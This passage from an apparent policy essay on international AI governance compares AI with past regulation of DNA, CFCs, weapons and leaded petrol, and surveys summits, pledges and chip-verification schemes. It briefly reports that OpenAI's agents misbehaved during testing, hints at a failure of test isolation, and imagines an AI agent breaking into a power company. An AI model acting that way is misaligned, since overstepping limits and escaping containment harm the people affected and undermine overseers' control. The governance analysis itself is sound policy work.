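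The law therefore gives companies little reason to withhold test results or incident reports, but it is a real obstacle to agreeing on a slower pace. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The executives' public support for Amodei is weak evidence of a binding agreement, but the suit could still make companies more cautious about discussing one.

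Official guidance would help only partly, because it covers what the agencies will prosecute, and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

### The argument about China

Donald Trump rejected the slowdown because he thought it would help China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said when he signed the White House accord, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Even a short delay could be disastrous if the first country to build a very powerful AI gained a lasting advantage, but it would matter much less if several countries could have such systems within months of each other.

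The evidence suggests that the United States leads China in AI but could lose that lead. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was about seven months behind the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a six-week delay by every American company would use up about a fifth of that lead, and the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it. His plan therefore works only if China also slows down or falls further behind, and he wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports.

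The seven-month figure compares published models, so it is weak evidence of what either country's companies have in their laboratories. Open-weight models also complicate the idea of a lead, because they let Chinese companies win customers whenever American models are unavailable. A slowdown can't withdraw models that anyone can already download. But if Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, slower progress at the leading American companies would slow them too.

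China's leaders may have similar suspicions. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, when the leader pauses, the country behind speeds up to overtake it. Cutting that country's chip supply isn't enough to prevent this, but making it more afraid of losing control of AI is. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China could therefore encourage restraint more than export controls would, although the controls may give countries more time.

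None of this is a good argument against safeguards that barely slow development. Companies can report incidents and keep the ability to shut down a model without delaying the next one. Protecting a model from theft also helps preserve a country's lead. Outside evaluation is cheap for a large company. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, or $200 million a year, which is little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue.

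Accidents also slow companies down. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for more than two weeks after its agents misbehaved, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. Isolating the test environment better would probably have delayed OpenAI less than the accident did.

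## How long earlier technologies took to regulate

Biologists had safety rules for recombinant DNA, the first method of genetic engineering, about three years after they began to worry about it. Leaded petrol for cars stayed on sale somewhere in the world until 2021, 99 years after a US government scientist first warned about it. The delays for ozone-depleting chemicals, biological weapons and nuclear weapons fall between these two.

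| Technology | First serious warning | Main rule adopted | In effect from | Coverage since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | US guidelines, July 1976 | July 1976 | Laboratories with federal grants, but not private companies |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | January 1989 | Every UN member by 2009 |
| Biological weapons | 1925 or earlier | Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | March 1975 | 189 countries by 2025, without inspections |
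| Nuclear weapons | 1944 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | March 1970 | Nearly every country, but four nuclear-armed ones are outside |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | First US rules, 1973 | July 1974 | Every country by July 2021 |

### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists found an easy way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers and spread. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments. Nobody had the legal power to enforce this pause, but no scientist is known to have broken it.

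About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, lawyers and 16 journalists also attended, and the scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict guidelines. The main principle, set out in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), was to match containment to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in July 1976, 24 months after Berg's request.

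The rules came this quickly largely because few laboratories were involved. Most of the leading researchers could fit in one conference hall, and most of the American ones depended on federal grants, so the NIH could impose rules without a new law. The organizers also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

The technique had already attracted a little commercial interest. Stanford filed a patent application on it in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded in 1976. But nobody had a product to sell yet, and the pause delayed most laboratories by only a few months.

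Later events support this explanation. The guidelines covered almost everyone as long as researchers depended on NIH funding, but they didn't bind companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to close that gap. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, and none passed.

It is less clear that the rules prevented any harm. Nobody has traced an outbreak to this research, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years, as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than Berg's group had feared. Congress hadn't written the guidelines into law, so the NIH could relax them easily, and the scientists lost little if they had been too cautious.

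### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. They are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in 1974. *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) recounts how scientists spent the following decade confirming it step by step.

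Manufacturers responded with full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC sprays in 1978, which was fairly easy because other propellants and simple pumps already existed. There were no such alternatives to the CFCs in refrigerators and foams, so governments did not restrict those uses.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had about a quarter of the market. According to Dialogue Earth, the company identified a replacement called HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But the replacement cost much more than CFCs, and nobody would buy it unless a rule restricted CFCs. DuPont cut back its research in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. Governments hesitated to restrict CFCs without a substitute.

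In May 1985, British researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. The cause was still in dispute, but the "ozone hole" alarmed the public. In September 1986, DuPont supported an international limit on CFCs. It feared that the United States would otherwise act alone and give European competitors an advantage. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the replacements.

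A campaign group's report, *Du Pont*, describes this as a strategy to dominate the next market. Falkner (2005) argues more generally that companies help shape environmental treaties because they direct technological innovation. Commercial advantage made a treaty acceptable to DuPont, but it took new evidence to get the company to accept a full phase-out. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, its chairman still told US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Within weeks, a panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

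Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it required industrial countries only to halve CFC production by 1998, according to MIT Technology Review (2007). The negotiators made the protocol easy to strengthen. A two-thirds majority of members can speed up the schedule for a chemical it already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. After several revisions, US CFC production ended by 1996.

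Two other provisions brought in countries that had stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs, and later some products containing them, from non-members, so a country that refused to join lost customers. In 1990, members created a multilateral fund through which rich countries pay poorer ones' extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries had until 2010 to end production.

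Many people cite the Montreal Protocol as a treaty that worked, but governments took 13 years to agree on it and another 23 to end CFC production almost everywhere. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until about 2066. HFC-134a, a CFC substitute, also turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas, so in 2016 members amended the protocol to cut the use of such substitutes.

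### Biological and chemical weapons

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons fairly quickly because they left out the hardest provisions to agree on. A 1925 treaty had already prohibited using the weapons in war, but countries could still make them. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. In November 1969 the United States unexpectedly gave up its own programme, since it had nuclear weapons and saw little need for biological ones. The Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971. The two superpowers then removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, four years after the British proposal.

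At the end of 1971, while diplomats were completing the treaty, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their secret programme. It came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and the country could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect, the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain and described the work. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories, but talks on how to do so broke down in 1996. Leitenberg writes that three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders as of 2014.

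#### The failed verification protocol

The treaty's members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, records that by July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part supported the chairman's text as the basis for an agreement. On July 25 the United States rejected the text, and the talks collapsed.

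American negotiator Donald Mahley gave his reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work, and that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, which often changed. Inspectors could therefore visit only a small fraction of sites, mostly in open countries that were unlikely to cheat. He added that visits could expose commercial secrets and defences against biological attack.

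Mahley was probably right that inspectors would have missed a small, well-hidden laboratory. But the Soviet programme needed dozens of facilities, and regular visits would at least have made plants on that scale harder to explain. Mahley ruled out any amendment of the text, and the treaty has had no inspectors in the 25 years since.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and took effect in April 1997. Chemical weapons production is easier to monitor because companies make the ingredients in a limited number of plants with recognizable equipment. Members can declare those plants, and inspectors can visit them repeatedly. In July 2023 the treaty's inspectors confirmed that the United States had destroyed the world's last declared stockpile. Undeclared weapons are still a problem. Syria joined in 2013, after a nerve-gas attack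 near Damascus, and investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

#### The talks in 2026

In 2022, members of the biological treaty set up a working group to strengthen it, and verification returned to the agenda after 21 years. By late August 2026, the group had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session is scheduled for December 7 to 11.

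A deal is further off than that percentage suggests. The group decides by consensus, and nothing it has agreed is binding until members accept the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions, although the United States also opposed several passages in August. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that countries still disagree about export controls on biological materials and equipment. Some want easier access for peaceful purposes, and others want to keep the right to refuse exports.

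If the session succeeds, the draft would set up one body to review new science and another to help poorer members. It would list verification topics for further discussion but wouldn't create inspections. The next five-yearly conference, in 2027, would then have to act on the report. The group's Brazilian chair has warned that some decisions may otherwise have to wait until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that the whole process could collapse without an agreement.

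### Nuclear weapons

Physicists warned about a nuclear arms race before anyone had built a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the risk with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. In September, two senior US science officials advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

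In March 1946, an American committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant, because its members didn't think inspections would be enough. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN's new atomic energy commission, presented a tougher version in June. Under his plan, no country could have used its Security Council veto to block punishment of violators.

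Much of the dispute was about which side would act first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium resources at the start, and the United States would have given up its bombs at the end. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order and required all atomic weapons to be destroyed within three months. In December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

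A better sequence might not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for failure. Joseph Stalin wanted his own bomb, and many American officials thought they would keep their monopoly for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to attack Soviet plants. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

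Governments then settled for less, founding the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries receiving it didn't make weapons. At first it could inspect only what a country had agreed to put under its supervision. After the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and China's first nuclear test in 1964, the superpowers found a common interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

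The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members agreed to do without them and accept IAEA inspections in return for access to civil nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and the IAEA had to seek wider powers.

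In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has probably slowed their spread, with help from American security guarantees to allies. The treaty has done much worse at disarmament. The nine countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a joint document for the third review conference in a row, this time because of Iran.

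### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned the next year that lead from exhausts could endanger public health. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill after exposure to the compound at a New Jersey refinery, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol.

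The manufacturer suspended sales while a government committee investigated. The committee had about seven months, during which it compared small groups of garage workers and drivers. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and wanted the government to keep studying the question. Congress never funded that research, so the industry paid for it instead.

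For about forty years, most of the evidence on leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the company that sold the lead additive. He held that nobody should restrict leaded petrol without proof that it harmed the public, and his own laboratory did most of the research that could have found such proof. Kehoe also thought that some lead in the body was natural, partly because he had found it in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, but those villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Americans carried perhaps a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

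The first US rules on leaded petrol were meant as much to protect catalytic converters as to protect health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and carmakers planned to meet its limits with these converters, but lead ruins them. General Motors, which had helped create the leaded petrol business, now needed unleaded fuel. In January 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol by July 1974. The agency also cut the lead allowed in ordinary petrol, and an appeals court upheld that rule in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

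The US didn't completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. In 2002, when the UN began a campaign to end sales everywhere, more than 100 countries still used it. Innospec, the last big producer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

### What made some rules faster

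Five conditions recur in these histories. The table compares seven moments when governments or scientists could have acted, including two when they failed to. The entries are rough judgements made in hindsight.

| Decision | Few producers | Detectable violations | Substitutes | Visible shock | Leaders gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1926 (failed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
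| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaded petrol, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Yes |

Leaded petrol is the most instructive case. In 1926 it had few producers, anyone could test the fuel, workers' deaths were public knowledge, and engineers knew that alcohol also prevented knocking. Regulation still failed because the leading companies expected to profit from lead and soon controlled the research. The main changes by 1973 were that independent evidence had appeared and the carmakers had turned against lead.

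The last column matches the outcomes best, but this is partly circular. A rule rarely passes unless powerful companies or countries accept it, and once they have accepted it, it is easy to find something they gained. The gains also differed, since the superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, while the biologists hoped to avoid harsher rules from Congress.

#### How AI and genetic engineering compare

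Frontier AI has few producers, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips they need. But controlling a handful of companies achieves less when open-weight models catch up with theirs in about seven months. Genetic engineering stopped being this concentrated long ago. In 1975, most of the important researchers could fit into one conference at Asilomar, but there are now more than 700 DNA suppliers, and beginners can buy a gene-editing kit. In this field, only mirror life still depends on a few laboratories.

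Violations of AI and genetic-engineering rules would be much harder to detect than violations of the CFC ban. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions soon fell. A forbidden AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. In biology, Mahley's objection has become stronger since 2001 because more laboratories can do more with less equipment.

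Some of the practices that biological rules restrict have good substitutes. DNA works just as well when the supplier screens its orders, and most families with an inherited disease can use embryo testing instead of gene editing. AI companies can replace risky practices too, for example by isolating their tests properly. But there is no substitute for a more capable model if the ability customers want is also the dangerous one, such as finding security holes.

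He Jiankui's gene-edited babies were a shock, and he was clearly responsible. China made the practice a specific crime 28 months later. The break-in at Hugging Face had a similar effect on the US Congress, where two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, but so far Congress has only introduced bills. The 2026 incidents did little visible damage, and the next shock may come too late to serve as a warning. The ozone hole was a useful warning because it appeared over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives, while there was still time to act.

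Large DNA suppliers would gain from compulsory screening, and some AI companies would gain from rules they already meet. But a limit on the pace of AI development would limit AI companies' growth, and none of them has a substitute product to sell, as chemical makers had with HFC-134a.

These conditions favour DNA screening more than any limit on AI, but screening also shows how weakly they predict the speed of regulation. By 2009 a few large suppliers dominated the market and had set common standards, yet the American rule came 17 years later. There had been no attack with mail-order DNA, and no company or legislator lost much by waiting.

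AI changes faster than any of the five earlier technologies did. CFC molecules were the same in 1987 as in 1974, so evidence from the start of the dispute still applied at the end. At the pace METR measured, the time horizon of AI agents would double five or six times in a period as short as the 24 months between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines. An AI treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol would need the protocol's provision for tightening limits by majority vote more than its original schedule of cuts.

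### Why famous cases can mislead

Asilomar and Montreal are famous largely because they worked, so they are a biased sample. Asbestos gets less attention as a model for new technologies. British factory inspectors described its dangers in 1898, but Britain didn't ban it until 1999, and the United States didn't ban the last type still in use there until 2024. The US workplace safety agency took an average of seven years to issue a standard. That average is a better guide to ordinary delays because it covers every major standard the agency issued over three decades.

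The bias can also work in the other direction. Few people write histories of hazards that a regulator quietly dealt with in a year, or of early warnings that turned out to be wrong. A fair sample would include both, as well as dangers that nobody tried to regulate. Without them, nobody can calculate from these cases how likely governments are to control AI in time.

Zaidi and Dafoe have the same problem because they study a single case, and one different event in 1945 or 1946 might have changed the outcome. They therefore rely less on the failure of the Baruch Plan than on how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions. The other histories are most useful when read the same way. DuPont's change of position a year before Montreal could have been luck, but the reason the company gave, fear of a rule that would bind only American companies, applies to any industry with foreign competitors.

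## Reaching international agreement now

The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, thinks governments have far less time to agree on AI. On December 2, 2026, he said the next six months would be essential in determining whether the leading AI powers can agree on safety measures (ABC Color, *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA*, 2026). Two days earlier, his government had disclosed that intruders had entered its computer networks, apparently with the help of AI tools. Governments and companies have signed many declarations on AI since 2023, but none gives anyone the power to make a company test a model or shut it down.

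### Summits, institutes and pledges

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they took on no duties. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure their models' risks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. One signer was China's Zhipu, now Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2. Each company judges for itself whether it has kept its promise, and less than two years later Anthropic, another signer, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

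The later summits asked for less. France called its February 2025 meeting an "action" summit and focused on adopting and investing in AI (CSIS, *France's AI Action Summit*). China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain declined, and Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). India held the fourth summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration containing only voluntary measures.

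The first two summits also led to a network of national AI institutes, including Britain's AISI and America's CAISI. Its members compare testing methods and have run joint tests, work that any future agreement would need. China isn't a member, and the network can't order a company to do anything.

One AI treaty is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened it for signature in September 2024. But it concerns human rights and democracy, exempts national security and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies, so it does little to regulate frontier models.

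The UN has been slower. In September 2024 its members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, according to Anews' *UN chief urges immediate action on global AI governance* (2025). The dialogue first met 22 months later, in Geneva in July 2026. *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay* (Gokmen, 2026) describes the panel as 40 people who are supposed to assess AI's real effects. The United States voted against their appointment. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules.

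### The Paris Call

France tried again on November 9, 2026, when the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the promises made by developers and governments. Developers will disclose the known abilities and risks of their systems, help qualified outsiders evaluate them and create ways to interrupt them. Test results that aren't sensitive will go into a public collection in a standard format. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including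 damage across borders.

The American and Chinese governments haven't signed the declaration, and neither have Google and Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Britain took part in the meeting but wasn't among the first signers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gives no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, doesn't object to the text but says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it will never work without regulators to follow it up.

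He is right about enforcement. The most important companies on the list are American, and the six governments can control them only when they sell in those six countries. Three of the six belong to the EU, where incident reporting is already compulsory for the largest models. The public collection of test results may be more useful than the promises, because companies currently describe the dangers of their models in ways that outsiders can't easily compare.

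### Two deadlines

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things no AI system or developer may do, and to have enforcement working by then. The organizers' examples included giving AI control over nuclear weapons and building a system that nobody can shut down. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement. The signers had allowed about 15 months, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention took four years from proposal to signing, even though it doesn't provide for inspections.

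In Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a new deadline by asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight (Digi24, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue this. If the UN takes as long as it did to hold its first dialogue, the framework will arrive in September 2028.

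### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Even that may be optimistic. In November 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, decided to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding. They did not agree to start writing rules until November 21, 2026. Experts have two years to prepare a text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate".

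About 100 of the 128 members wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and a single objection can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that weapons with some autonomous abilities have raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Even if the experts finish on time and governments make the text binding, countries still have to ratify it. The convention's last new protocol, on unexploded munitions, took three years to come into force. At that pace, the first binding rules on autonomous weapons would apply in about 2031, 18 years after the talks began.

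Governments can move much faster if they proceed without the countries that object. In October 1996, Canada invited countries to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the same convention. Fourteen months later, 122 countries signed the treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear Russia. The ban still greatly reduced the use of mines, because many countries that had used them joined. But an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers.

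### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

Governments that distrust each other will want verification before they accept burdensome limits. AI training takes so many chips that inspectors have something to look for. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. A run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's law, would keep 100,000 of these chips busy for about a month and use around 150 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes.

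Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. A trusted server can send a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Nvidia recently announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, according to Lau and colleagues. The method can't identify the building or locate a chip that the owner keeps offline, but inspectors would have a reason to visit if a chip stopped replying.

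Next they need to know what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers declare their large training runs and keep records of the data and settings. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code that doesn't reveal the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer which declared run each came from. They could then repeat a small part of that run from the records to see if it produced the same fingerprint.

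Repeating the run would expose trade secrets if inspectors could copy the data. It would therefore have to take place in a sealed computing centre that both sides had examined and whose only output was whether the results matched. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar equipment to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design.

Governments can already find large data centres using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales. They can also send inspectors and protect employees who report violations. Other measures need years of work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification, based on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. Many of the technical parts had yet to be built or tested against a determined adversary. New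 security features also would not cover the millions of chips already in use, so inspectors would have to attach devices to those chips or wait for companies to replace them.

Waiting would make an agreement harder to verify. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after three years training the same model would take about 3,700 H100s for a month instead of 100,000. A developer could hide that many in an ordinary data centre. The parties to an agreement would have to lower its threshold regularly and inspect more sites each time. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether chips are serving customers or improving the next model, so a limit on using AI to improve AI would be harder to verify than a limit on the size of training runs.

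Dangerous biological work is harder to detect than a 150-megawatt training run, because a few people in a small laboratory can do it with equipment that thousands of legitimate laboratories own. This was one of the American objections to inspections in 2001. DNA suppliers are easier to check, because anyone can place a disguised but harmless order and see whether the supplier ships it, as Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues did. A government could test foreign suppliers this way without sending inspectors abroad, although it would probably need the other government's consent to avoid breaking local law.

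### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. In Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official statements from both governments, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that it is unclear when the channel will open, which incidents it will cover or what each side must disclose. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also plan to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

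An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered an attack. US officials could use the channel to explain what had happened, but they could explain only what they knew, so the channel depends on better reporting rules in the US.

A hotline would also have to survive a political crisis. Beijing suspended an earlier one in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and the two countries used it little after agreeing to restore it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A more basic problem is that most governments have no AI department, so it isn't obvious whom to call, as Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, says in ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi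 Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says "no major military operation" should begin without a human. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says only that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI safety and AI that stays under human control. Generals on both sides have their own reasons to keep the promise, but neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping it.

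Chips remain a source of conflict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Agreements that don't need every country

Governments could make progress in at least four ways without a universal treaty. The speeds in the table are rough estimates that assume the necessary governments want to act.

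| Route | Likely speed | Coverage | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China arrangement on DNA screening | One to two years | Suppliers in both countries, including the third of the world's suppliers that are in China | Neither country yet requires all its suppliers to screen |
| Agreement among countries with the chips and leading companies | About a year to sign, several more to verify fully | Nearly all frontier training | The US government opposes it |
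| Technical standards | Two to four years each | Companies that choose them or have customers who insist | Voluntary unless a law refers to them |
| Market-access rules | One to seven years | Every company that sells in the market | Models that companies use only internally |

DNA screening is a promising subject for the two rivals, according to ChinaTalk, because a country that screens its orders is safer even if the other doesn't. ChinaTalk calls this "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each country does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has done it. Arms control is "contingent" cooperation, because a country that keeps the agreement while the other secretly cheats ends up weaker. Screening also costs little, and ChinaTalk cites an estimate for Britain that every pound spent on it prevents £3.50 in losses.

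ChinaTalk also suggests that parts of China's existing Biosecurity Law could plausibly be read as calling for screening. If so, Beijing could act without a new law. The United States would probably be slower, since only Congress can extend screening to suppliers' private customers. Even a successful agreement between the two countries would not cover suppliers elsewhere.

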